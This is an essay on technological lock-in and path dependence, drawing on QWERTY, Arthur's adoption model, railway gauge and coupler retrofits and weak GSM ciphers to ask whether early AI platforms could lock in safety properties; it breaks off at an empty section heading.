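# Can early AI platforms lock in safety properties? Evidence from standards wars, telecoms and AI since 2022

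## How a technology becomes locked in, and what that could mean for AI safety

Lock-in occurs when a choice persists because so many others have adopted it, even when people know of a better alternative. Economists took up the idea in the 1980s to explain why typewriter keyboards, railways and power stations still reflect decisions their first designers made for quite different reasons. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions.

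Since late 2022 a few AI models have come into very wide use, and people have built a model ecosystem of interfaces, tools, derived models and habits around each one. Parts of these ecosystems could outlast the models by decades. The question is whether those parts include safety properties, and how far a later competitor or regulator could still add what the first developers left out.

A safety property is a feature that limits harm. It may be a practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Several large developers have written such practices into a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. A safety property may also be an interface rule, which is a requirement in a protocol, such as that a program prove its identity before an AI model gives it data. Or it may be an evaluation norm, the accepted way of testing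 whether a model is safe. There is no reason to expect all of these to become locked in at the same rate. A company's managers can decide to change its own practices. An interface rule binds the people on both ends of a connection, so neither can change it alone. A laboratory can adopt a new safety test at any time, but its results will no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

Adding a safety property to a system already in wide use is called a retrofit. Laws that require retrofits often include a transition rule, which exempts existing products or gives them more time to comply. The oldest equipment may then be the last to change.

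### Why old choices persist

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, a six-page paper by Paul David (1985), opened the modern debate about lock-in with the history of the standard typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout came about partly to stop the keys jamming on an early machine that soon went out of use. In David's account, as retold in Douglas Puffert's encyclopedia article on path dependence, the layout won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. QWERTY became a de facto standard, meaning that it became standard through adoption. Formal standards are issued by recognised standards bodies such as ISO.

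David named three conditions that together produce this kind of persistence. First, the parts of the system have to fit one another. A keyboard is of little use without typists trained on it, and a wagon is of little use on track of another gauge. Second, the technology has to offer increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. These returns often come from network effects, in which each user benefits when more people use the same or a compatible product. Third, the investments, whether in machinery or skills, have to be hard to reverse.

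Durable equipment alone would not lock in a technology, because owners replace an old machine once running it costs more than replacing it. Hardly anybody types on a machine from the 1870s, yet the QWERTY layout survives because new keyboards are used by typists who learned on old ones. For the same reason, manufacturers value backward compatibility, the ability of new equipment or software to work with the old. Each compatible generation keeps the original choice in use.

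Over time, a technology builds up an installed base, meaning the equipment, software and trained people already committed to it. Each user faces a switching cost, which is whatever they must spend or lose to move to something else. Puffert points out that the conditions have different effects. Investments that are hard to reverse create the switching costs, while interrelated parts and increasing returns make it impractical to change bit by bit and expensive to change all at once, since many separate owners would have to move together. An interface rule for AI systems meets David's conditions most clearly. A company's internal testing practice meets them only if customers, auditors or laws come to depend on it.

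### The arithmetic of tipping

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this feedback mathematically, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the much-cited *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, adopters reach a market one at a time, in random order. Each chooses technology A or B and keeps it for good. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. An adopter gains a fixed amount plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology.

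| Adopter | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type (prefers A) | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type (prefers B) | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters who have already chosen A and B, and r and s are the bonuses that each earlier adopter adds for the two types.

In the example that Puffert adapts from Arthur, adopters initially value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, a gap of 2. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. An S-type, who prefers B, therefore chooses A when 0.1 × (n_A − n_B) is greater than 2, which happens when A leads by more than 20 adopters. Suppose 80 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B. An S-type would now get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 6 = 16 from B, a tie. One more adopter of A raises its value to 16.1. From then on, every newcomer of either type picks A, and each choice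 widens the lead.

Until that point the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on a fair coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix from a journal of social simulation, treats it as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, positions from which there is no way back. If adopters settle a tie by keeping to their natural preference, the barriers lie at +21 and −21. Write x for the current lead of A, n_S for the upper barrier and n_R for the lower one. With equal arrivals, the probability that the market ends up with A is

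(x − n_R) / (n_S − n_R).

(The appendix prints this with the terms reversed, which gives the probability for B, though its own general formula reduces to the version above.)

From an even start, A has a 50% chance of becoming locked in. With a lead of ten adopters, its chance is (10 + 21)/42, or about 74%, even if it got that lead only because of who happened to arrive early. The expected time to lock-in is 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions from an even start and 11 × 31 = 341 from a lead of ten.

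Chance decides the result when tastes divide almost evenly, and matters much less otherwise. If 55% of arrivals prefer A instead of 50%, the general formula gives A about a 98.5% probability of winning from an even start.

In this version neither technology is better for everybody, so the outcome may be arbitrary without being wasteful. In Arthur's second example, all adopters are alike and the outcome is wasteful in the long run. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. The two would have been worth the same after thirty adoptions each, and after ninety A is worth 19, where B would have been worth 31.

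Arthur concluded from this that a government with a clear favourite does best to tilt the process at the outset, because small subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in. His table shows how steeply the required subsidy rises with delay. If adopters are counted in steps of ten, making B prevail from the beginning takes a subsidy of 6 units for each of the first ten adopters and 3 for each of the next ten, or 90 in total, after which B's payoff matches that of an untried A. Waiting until ninety people have chosen A raises the total to 450. However, the early subsidiser has to know which technology will turn out better, and Arthur warned that eventual returns may be hard to ascertain.

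Arthur also kept the model simple on purpose. Adopters can't wait or look ahead, and nobody owns A or B or can cut its price. The pool of adopters is infinite, which matters because a finite pool can run out before lock-in occurs. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, ran Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters, a preference gap of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.01. When they halved the bonus, lock-in often failed to appear. Halving the bonus raises the lead needed for lock-in from 61 adopters to 121, and the random walk's expected time to reach it from about 3,700 adoptions to about 14,600, more than the 10,000 adopters available. A market with real network effects can therefore stay open for as long as anybody cares about it.

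In the simulation, when adopters ignored any lead smaller than 5% of the market and followed their own taste, nine runs out of ten produced no lock-in. Once a market had locked in, making the losing technology ten times more attractive did not reverse it, but removing the network effect for one group of adopters tended to bring competition back. This suggests that a later entrant with a safer product may gain more from being compatible with the leader than from being better than it, at least if the real market resembles the simulated one.

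### What the critics dispute

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have attacked both the examples and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is inferior to its best-known rival, the 1930s Dvorak layout. David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak recovered the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis traced the most dramatic claims to dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. Puffert quotes the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman's higher estimate of about 10%, but accepts that retraining would cost more than it gained. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and judged each member of the QWERTY family an efficient adaptation to its own setting.

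This makes the most famous case of lock-in look rather small, but it doesn't refute David's history. Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed his point about the typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but didn't show that any did while QWERTY was taking over.

Liebowitz and Margolis set out their theoretical argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), which sorts path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like the side on which someone parts their hair. In the second, people come to regret the choice, though nobody could have known better at the time. Only in the third is the error remediable, meaning that a feasible way to reach a better outcome exists, or once existed, and people fail to use it. They argued that the first two are common and that only the third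 would show a failure of markets, and they doubted that anyone had found a real example of it.

They doubt it because people can anticipate later payoffs. If adopters can see all of Arthur's second table and expect more than thirty others to follow, each can work out that B will have the highest payoff. If adopters cannot see it, someone else may. An owner of B can sell below cost at first, or pay early adopters to join, and recover the money later from the larger gains. Arthur's result needs an unusual situation in which someone knows that B is better, adopters know only their own immediate payoff, and no one turns the difference into profit.

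Their example is the contest between home video formats. Sony released Betamax in 1975 with a one-hour tape in a cassette the size of a paperback. JVC's rival format, VHS, used a larger cassette that held two hours. The American firm RCA wanted a machine that could record a football game, and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, had a four-hour version working within six weeks. RCA began selling it in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, despite Sony's two-year head start. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the two formats were technically very close and that buyers cared about playing time, although Betamax is popularly remembered as the better system.

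They seem to be right about that, and the episode also shows that a head start doesn't always decide a market. But Puffert points to work by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that suppliers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Deliberate strategy gave VHS its lead and feedback then drove out its rival, so foresight and path dependence can operate in the same market.

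Puffert's wider reply is that the interesting cases are mostly ones where foresight was poor, so classing them as regrettable but unavoidable does not make them unimportant. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, more sharply accused the critics of circular reasoning for assuming that markets cannot have failed because someone would have made money by correcting the failure. That confuses what is profitable for an individual firm in its present situation with what would be best for everyone together. He also asked why those who suspect a large loss must measure it when those who presume a small one need not. The complaint is fair, but it leaves the losses unmeasured, and David acknowledged in a later paper that judging the cost of a lock-in raises difficult questions about how history would otherwise have gone.

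The test of remediability is worth keeping for safety, whichever side one takes. Anyone who proposes a retrofit has to say what feasible arrangement would achieve it and whether preventing the harm is worth the cost.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

Most of this argument concerns products that are better or worse for their users, but a model's safety often affects other people. A customer can complain or leave if a model leaks their documents. But when a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, it harms people who had no part in choosing it.

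The critics' main remedy is then much weaker. Suppose A and B are equally useful to adopters, but every adoption of A imposes a loss of 3 on outsiders. An owner of B could pay early adopters to join, but could not recover the money later, because B is worth no more to its customers than A is, and the people who gain from B are not its customers. Nobody can profit from fixing the problem, even if everyone sees it.

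Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that harm to third parties is an old problem in economics, that it arises without any network effects, and that the old remedies of liability and regulation are available. That is true, and it means that lock-in does not explain why the unsafe product wins in the first place. But lock-in makes the remedy more expensive with every adoption, as in the jump from 90 to 450. Their claim is also narrower than the tone of the debate suggests. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) said that allegations of inferior lock-in lacked empirical support "in private markets" and that less is known about nonmarket contexts. Harm that has no market price is close to those nonmarket contexts.

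Puffert's strongest example comes from a gap of this general kind, between private and social returns. British railways went on hauling coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates, however antiquated, or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%, with a return to society of about 24% a year. But a railway would have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone, so no single company found the change profitable. It came only after the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries. (Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a cheap way of making small deliveries; Scott found that few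 coal users benefited from these.)

Nationalisation in effect created a control point, a place in a system where a few actors can make everyone else change. Web browsers are a modern example. Puffert notes that Scott never worked out whether the benefit would have covered the cost of changing the institutions, so even this case does not settle the dispute over remediable error.

Network effects also give us reason to expect weak security in the first version of a product. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that a firm racing for a market with strong network effects acts rationally when it releases its product first and secures it later. An early lead may win the whole market, and a delay for security work may lose it. The firm must also attract people to write software for its platform, and strict security makes their work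 harder. Anderson reasoned from incentives and examples and did not measure a sample of products, so this is a tendency, not a law. If it holds, designers make their security choices early, when they have the least time for them, and put off repairs until the installed base is largest.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a case where the choice of design affects safety. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use graphite and gas, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light water came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. When a market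 for civilian nuclear power emerged, Westinghouse and General Electric already knew how to build light-water reactors.

They then offered utilities fixed-price contracts, and American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Learning played some part. Cowan cites one estimate that the first completed plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12%, and the second by a further 4%. Gains that shrink this quickly would leave room for rivals in Arthur's model. Expectations seem to account for the rest. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, but the reactors that utilities ordered that year were to produce 926 on average, so buyers were committing themselves to machines that nobody had yet run.

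This fits what David meant by a historical accident. The decisive choice can be rational and unsurprising, as long as the people who made it gave little weight to the consequences that matter to people now. The navy gave them little weight because it was choosing an engine for a submarine.

It is much less certain that the world ended up with the wrong reactor. Cowan defined the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived, which nobody can observe for designs that engineers never developed to the same degree. Cost estimates from 1954 put two light-water types at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 6.5 and a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3, and their compiler thought even the widest of these differences might fall within the margin of error. Operating records up to 1987 favoured heavy water,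 but Cowan warned that they took no account of differences in regulation, and that light water looked much better if one compared countries instead of individual reactors. Some engineers in the 1980s argued for "inherently safe" designs, but a design on paper has no accident record to compare with that of hundreds of working plants. On this evidence, light water's early lead explains its dominance fairly well, but we cannot conclude that a different start would have made nuclear power safer.

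### Who applies this to AI

The most direct use of such history is *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), by a group working with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports international cooperation on AI. The group compared efforts to make rules and systems work together in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. They concluded that incompatible systems take considerably more effort to reconcile once entrenched, and that the window for coordinated frameworks in AI "may be rapidly closing". Their model of early success is the telegraph convention of 1865, in which twenty nations agreed on common standards while the network was still growing.

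Their own cases also show the danger of acting early. The European Union designed its 2007 INSPIRE directive, on sharing environmental data, around static datasets. When real-time sensors arrived, the Netherlands had to build costly interfaces to connect its air-quality systems. Faveri and colleagues therefore recommend early definitions and measurements within frameworks that can adapt. This is sensible advice but hard to follow, because a standard's network effect depends on its staying the same. They also conclude from the history of telecommunications that a system designed for parties who trust one another becomes a liability when that trust fails.

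*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a longer report from the same group funded by Google's charitable arm, distinguishes technical interoperability, the connection of systems and services, from regulatory interoperability, the deliberate overlap of rules between countries or organisations. It cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. So many standards are a sign of fragmentation. If a single set of formal safety standards were already locked in, firms would have little doubt about which to follow.

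In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises forecasts in which AI gradually and smoothly takes control away from people. Jedlička lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that could redirect such a course. The list also includes public opposition and differences between political regimes, which Jedlička thinks may make AI's path branch or reverse. David similarly said that most real technological lock-ins are disrupted more often than those of keyboards and track gauges, which are convenient illustrations because they stabilised so long ago.

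None of this work measures how strongly AI users are locked in, and at least one of Arthur's assumptions, that adopters choose once and never switch, looks doubtful for AI. Developers can use several competing models at once (multi-homing), and anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. How much this weakens lock-in depends on how much work and money it takes to switch models in practice. Even if switching is easy and cheap, the competing models may all connect to other software through the same protocol and report results on the same safety tests. Users could then change models every month while still relying on the protocol and testing norm that the first adopters established.

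## Railway gauge and automatic couplers

In the 1880s and 1890s, American railroads replaced two standards around which they had built much of their business. Southern railroads changed their track gauge, the distance between the rails, in two days without any legal requirement to do so. The gauge had mainly affected costs. Railroads also replaced their method of coupling cars, which killed hundreds of workers a year and injured thousands. That change took until about 1900, thirteen years after the industry had agreed on a better design, and Congress had to set the deadline.

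### How Stephenson's gauge spread

The English engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience on coal tramways near Newcastle, whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America. Puffert recounts that a rival team bid for the contract with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. If that team had won, much of the world might easily have ended up with wider track.

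Engineers went on arguing about gauge for decades. In the late 1830s locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge too tight for the more powerful engines they wanted to build, and some civil engineers expected broader track to give more speed and comfort. Railways in several new regions, including parts of South Asia and Australia, therefore chose broad gauges. Changes in locomotive design soon removed much of the broad gauges' advantage. By the 1860s promoters were recommending narrow gauges, because narrow track can curve more sharply around hills and needs fewer bridges and tunnels. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century, until 1892.

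Most engineers have thought Stephenson's gauge narrower than ideal, but more than half of the world's railway routes use it, mainly because new lines nearly always used the same gauge as the lines they joined.

In the United States each railroad's chief engineer chose the gauge, and few people expected the lines to form a national network. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) lists seven gauges that American builders had used by the end of the 1840s. Only two, which differed by half an inch, were close enough for the same trains to run on both. In the 1850s every break of gauge delayed a through shipment by a full day while workers moved the freight between cars by hand. By the 1870s railroads had steam hoists that lifted a car so that workers could put wheels of another width under it. This took a few minutes for one car but much longer for a train, and the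 mismatched cars damaged the track and could tip over on curves.

### The Southern conversion of 1886

By the early 1880s, nearly all American railroads outside the South had moved to Stephenson's gauge or one compatible with it, but nearly 70% of Southern track still had a 5-foot gauge. Two large lines between the Midwest and the South converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors and showed them how to convert.

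Most of the other large Southern carriers belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight rates since 1875. In July 1885 its railroads decided to convert the following year, and in February 1886 they settled the details and the date. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which matched an important connecting line and was close enough to 4 feet 8½ inches for trains to run on both. In the weeks beforehand they prepared the track and took some of their cars and locomotives out of service to adjust the wheels. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over the next 36 hours, workers moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of line, and by the evening of 1 June trains were running again. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

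Gross estimates the total cost at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in today's money. One railroad spent roughly 1.6 times what breaks of gauge had directly cost it the previous year, so the work could pay for itself quite soon.

Conversion would not have paid for a railroad acting alone. A line on the edge of the South would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, and a line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The cartel gave the railroads a place to agree on a gauge and a date. Because it also fixed prices, each member could expect to keep the savings and recover its costs. Gross found almost no change in the cartel's rates in the year after the conversion, so the railroads kept the savings, though shippers got faster service. On the shortest route in the sample, about 500 miles, rail traffic rose by an estimated 50% and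 steamship traffic fell by 30%, but the conversion had no detectable effect on total shipments.

Congress banned the cartel's system of sharing traffic in 1887 and outlawed such combinations altogether in 1890, so the same arrangement would have been illegal four years later. Gross suggests that without collusion or mergers the change might not have happened then or on that scale. This is plausible for the South but not a general rule. Other American regions had already given up gauges of 4 feet 10 inches, 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet, which Puffert attributes to the growth of large railway systems and to ordinary cooperation between independent companies.

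Elsewhere, breaks of gauge have lasted much longer. When Puffert wrote in the 2000s, Spain still had one at the French border, and an estimated cost of $5 billion had ruled out conversion. India still used two gauges on a large scale and Australia three, although both had recently made substantial progress toward a common gauge. In these places, separate networks had grown large before anyone saw much value in joining them.

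The South's two-day conversion was also easier because most of the country already used the standard it was joining, so nobody had to persuade the majority to switch. Puffert notes that wherever a region has resolved its differences of gauge, it has settled on one of the earliest gauges. The conversions removed the incompatibility and locked in Stephenson's choice more firmly.

### Why link-and-pin couplers maimed workers

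Until the 1890s most American freight cars were joined by an iron link, held at each end by a pin. To couple two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they came together, lifted the link by hand to guide it into the oncoming car, and dropped the pin. If his attention slipped, he could lose his fingers. To uncouple them, he had to go back between the cars and pull a pin, often while they were moving.

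*A Dangerous Ride* (Hutchinson 2012) describes two accidents from the last months of 1877. The brakeman Edward Smith, who had lost all but two of his fingers in earlier couplings, had a hand crushed in another. John Restorf stepped between two moving cars to uncouple them, which was common practice, and caught a foot on a railroad tie. The cars cut off both his lower legs, and he died 13 days later. Lost fingers were so common that people could recognise a veteran brakeman by his hands. According to the railroad history site ORHF, a later president of the trainmen's union had lost the ends of two fingers coupling cars.

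In the year to June 1891, American railroads reported 2,660 employees killed and 26,140 injured. Coupling and uncoupling accounted for nearly 16% of the deaths and over 36% of the injuries. President Benjamin Harrison gave these figures to Congress, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904) quotes them.

The railroads paid for little of this harm. Courts usually denied a claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a fellow employee. The historian Mark Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that surveys from about 1900 found that families received compensation for only about half of workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

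### Why no railroad changed alone

Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, had patented a better coupler in 1873. He hooked the fingers of his two hands together, saw that opening either hand released both, and whittled a working model. Two such couplers lock when the cars meet, so nobody has to guide a link between them. *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, an article in the magazine Invention & Technology, reports that the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested the device in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but left its 5,000 freight cars as they were. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted the coupler for passenger cars in 1876 and kept link-and-pin on 13,697 freight cars.

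Passenger cars mostly stayed on their owner's lines, while freight cars travelled all over the country and had to couple with other railways' cars. That seems to be the main reason for the difference, though passenger fleets were also far smaller and cheaper to refit.

A coupling between two freight cars is automatic only if both have suitable couplers. If a share p of all cars have them, and cars meet at random, then the share of couplings that are automatic is p × p. With 10% of cars converted, only 1% of couplings would be automatic, and with half converted, 25% would be. The real figures were probably higher, because a railroad's own cars met one another more often than this assumes. An early adopter therefore paid the full price of converting each car but prevented very few injuries.

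It might even have caused some. In *Johnson*, the government's lawyers told the Court that the old couplings had been especially dangerous when used with patent devices that did not fit them. Manufacturers could make an automatic coupler with a slot and a hole for the old link and pin, which let converted cars run in mixed trains, but a man still had to go between the cars to use the link and pin.

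### The Master Car Builders choose a design

By 1887 inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers, which gave railroads another reason to put off choosing one. The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired cars, had raised the subject at its meetings and shelved it year after year. It began to study the question seriously in 1885, tested a selection of designs, and adopted the Janney type as its standard in 1887.

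The association standardised the outline of the coupler where it meets its partner. Webb, in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, explains that makers could still vary the mechanism and the way they fixed it to the car. Standardising the interface therefore left makers free to compete on the rest of the design. In 1888 the owners of Janney's patent waived two parts of it so other firms could make matching couplers without paying a licence fee.

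The standard was only a recommendation, and a year later more than nine in ten of the almost one million freight cars still lacked safety couplers. Invention & Technology attributes this to everyone waiting for everyone else. A few states had passed coupler laws during the 1880s, but these had little effect and conflicted with one another. According to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993), the conflicts led parts of the industry to ask for a federal standard, even though the railroads had generally opposed safety laws because of the cost.

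The most persistent campaigner was Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed. Railroad lobbyists told legislators that his proposals would cost $25–30 million and bankrupt the industry. The new Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, published its first accident statistics in 1889–90. President Harrison asked Congress for a law in four annual messages in a row.

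### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* in the last days of President Harrison's term, and it became law on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, every car that railroads hauled in interstate traffic had to have couplers that joined automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Trains also needed enough power brakes for the engineer to control their speed from the locomotive.

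The Act did not name Janney's coupler or any other. It left the railroads' association to set the height of the bars that carry the couplers, and told the Commission to do so if the association failed. Each violation carried a penalty of $100. A worker hurt by equipment that broke the law no longer lost his claim because he had accepted the risk by staying in the job. The Commission could give railroads more time to comply if they showed good cause.

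The railroads needed more time, as only 68% of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898. The Commission first extended the deadline by two years. On 21 December 1899, eleven days before that extension ran out, it granted another seven months, which the government's Monthly Catalog lists under *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*. The railroads thus had until 1 August 1900, more than seven years after the Act.

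Four days after that date, a brakeman named Johnson had to couple an engine to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the two makes did not work together. Johnson went between the vehicles and lost a hand. A federal appeals court held that the railroad had complied with the law because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. Under that reading, a railroad could have fitted every car with the safety device and still sent men between them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1904, holding that the couplers on vehicles being joined had to couple with each other. By then Congress had amended the law to make this requirement explicit.

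### How much the law changed

*Railway Equipment* reports that 1,770,558 of 1,797,260 locomotives and cars (98.5%) had automatic couplers by mid-1903. Webb gives 99.3% for 1910. Trains across North America still use couplers of Janney's basic design, which has now lasted far longer than the device it replaced.

McDonald reprints yearly figures for deaths and injuries in coupling and uncoupling. Dividing them by the number of trainmen employed gives these rates:

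| Year | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate fell by about 59% and the injury rate by about 77%. The Act does not explain all of this decline, because more than half of the fall in the death rate came in the year to 1894, long before any coupler deadline. The number of trainmen fell by 11% that year, and each of them probably made fewer couplings because traffic slumped.

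The railroads had also started to convert before the law. Aldrich dates this to the years after 1888 and notes that automatic couplers and better brakes raised productivity as well as safety. By Webb's figures, less than 8% of equipment had automatic couplers in 1889 and 68% had them by mid-1898, so the Act could in principle account for most of the rise. But some of the rise came before 1893, and some of the rest might have happened without the Act, because new technologies often spread faster after initial adoption.

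The injury figures around the final deadline are better evidence that the law worked. The injury rate barely changed between 1897 and 1899, then fell by 60% in two years. If these years ended on 30 June, as the Commission's did in 1891, the 1901 figure covers almost exactly the first year of full enforcement. The p × p rule would also lead us to expect this late drop. With 68% of cars converted, fewer than half of random couplings are automatic, and with 98.5% converted, 97% are. Most of the benefit comes from the last third of the cars, which belonged to owners who had not converted voluntarily.

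The effect on deaths is much less clear. The rate in 1904 was slightly higher than in 1899. McDonald warns that reporting was inconsistent, and a trade journal of the time suggested that more complete reporting had hidden part of the improvement. British figures provide a rough check because the American law did not apply in Britain. By Aldrich's figures, the coupling death rate fell by 35% among American trainmen and 11% among British trainmen from 1895 to 1901. The Act therefore probably saved lives, though fewer than a simple before-and-after comparison implies. It addressed only one of many hazards, and the death rate of American trainmen from all causes rose from 6.45 to 7.35 per thousand over the same six years.

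### Why both retrofits worked

In both cases the replacement standard was chosen before the changeover date. The South could adopt the gauge its neighbours already used, and Congress legislated six years after the car builders had picked a coupler. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a chapter of a 1978 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, observes that early railroad safety laws often required every carrier to use technology that was already available.

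A common date mattered for both gauge and couplers, but for different reasons. Trains cannot run on track of the wrong width, so connected Southern lines had to convert together or lose traffic. Old and new couplers could work in the same train, which made a gradual change possible but also let slow owners wait, and the deadline was postponed twice.

It also helped that the railroads owned the track and most of the cars, unlike the British railways that had to keep hauling the collieries' small coal wagons. The Act made railroads responsible for any other owners' cars they hauled. A private owner could keep an old coupler, but no railroad could lawfully take the car across a state line. This made the railroads a control point, so Congress did not have to pursue every owner separately.

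The gauge change and the coupler change differed in who gained from them. Southern railroads kept the savings from a common gauge, so they needed only a way to coordinate. Much of the gain from safer couplers went to brakemen, whose injuries had cost their employers very little. Agreement on a coupler standard in 1887 was not enough, and the last third of the cars changed only under a legal deadline.

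## Weak encryption in GSM mobile phones

European engineers developed GSM, the digital mobile phone standard also known as 2G, during the 1980s. The first network opened in Finland in December 1991, according to Crypto Museum's *GSM*, and the standard soon spread far beyond Europe. GSM encrypts the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station, but governments had pressed for weak ciphers and the designers largely gave way. GSM's main cipher dates from 1988–89, and researchers broke it in practice around 2010. Some networks still use it, even though people replace phones much more often than railways replace cars, which might have made a bad cipher easier to get rid of than a link-and-pin coupler.

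### How the ciphers came to be weak

Anyone with a cheap radio scanner could listen to calls on the analogue networks before GSM, as GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, has pointed out. The designers of GSM wanted to stop this, but they aimed only to make a mobile call as secure as one on the fixed telephone network, as Brookson explained in *GSM Security* (1994). Fixed lines had no encryption, so the engineers encrypted only the radio link. Operators also needed to bill the right customer, so each phone had to prove its identity to the network.

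GSM did not require the network to prove its identity to the phone, and nobody had asked the designers to protect customers against a false base station. In *On the Security of 3GPP Networks*, Walker, writing from inside the operator Vodafone, attributes GSM's main problems more to deliberate restrictions of this kind than to faulty mechanisms.

The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. GSM's engineers originally wanted 128 bits. Jan Arild Audestad, who worked on the standard for Norway's Telenor, recalled that the British wanted 48, while the West Germans wanted strong encryption to keep East Germany from listening. The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014) reports a compromise at an effective length of 54 bits. Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from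 the UK* explains that the key had 64 bits but the last ten were always zero, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 1,024. The engineers were recalling events from some 25 years earlier, but four of them gave the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten similar accounts of the pressure.

The resulting cipher, A5/1, soon ran into export controls as operators outside western Europe took up GSM. ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) says that experts at the European telecommunications standards institute designed a second cipher, A5/2, between November 1992 and March 1993, which national authorities would allow companies to export more widely. (Some later accounts date A5/2 to 1989.) Operators in Europe and in the main Western export-control group could use A5/1, and everyone else got A5/2. The experts reported that they had found no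 practical way to eavesdrop on calls encrypted with A5/2, but the industry kept both designs secret, so outsiders could not check this claim.

So that customers could use their phones on other companies' networks abroad, the operators' policy required future phones to support A5/1, A5/2 and unencrypted connections. This put A5/2, the weaker of the two ciphers, even into phones sold in countries whose own networks never used it.

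The designers expected to replace ciphers eventually. The second phase of the standard had room for seven ciphers so that operators could phase out old ones, but it gave nobody the power to make them do so.

### Why a better cipher is not enough

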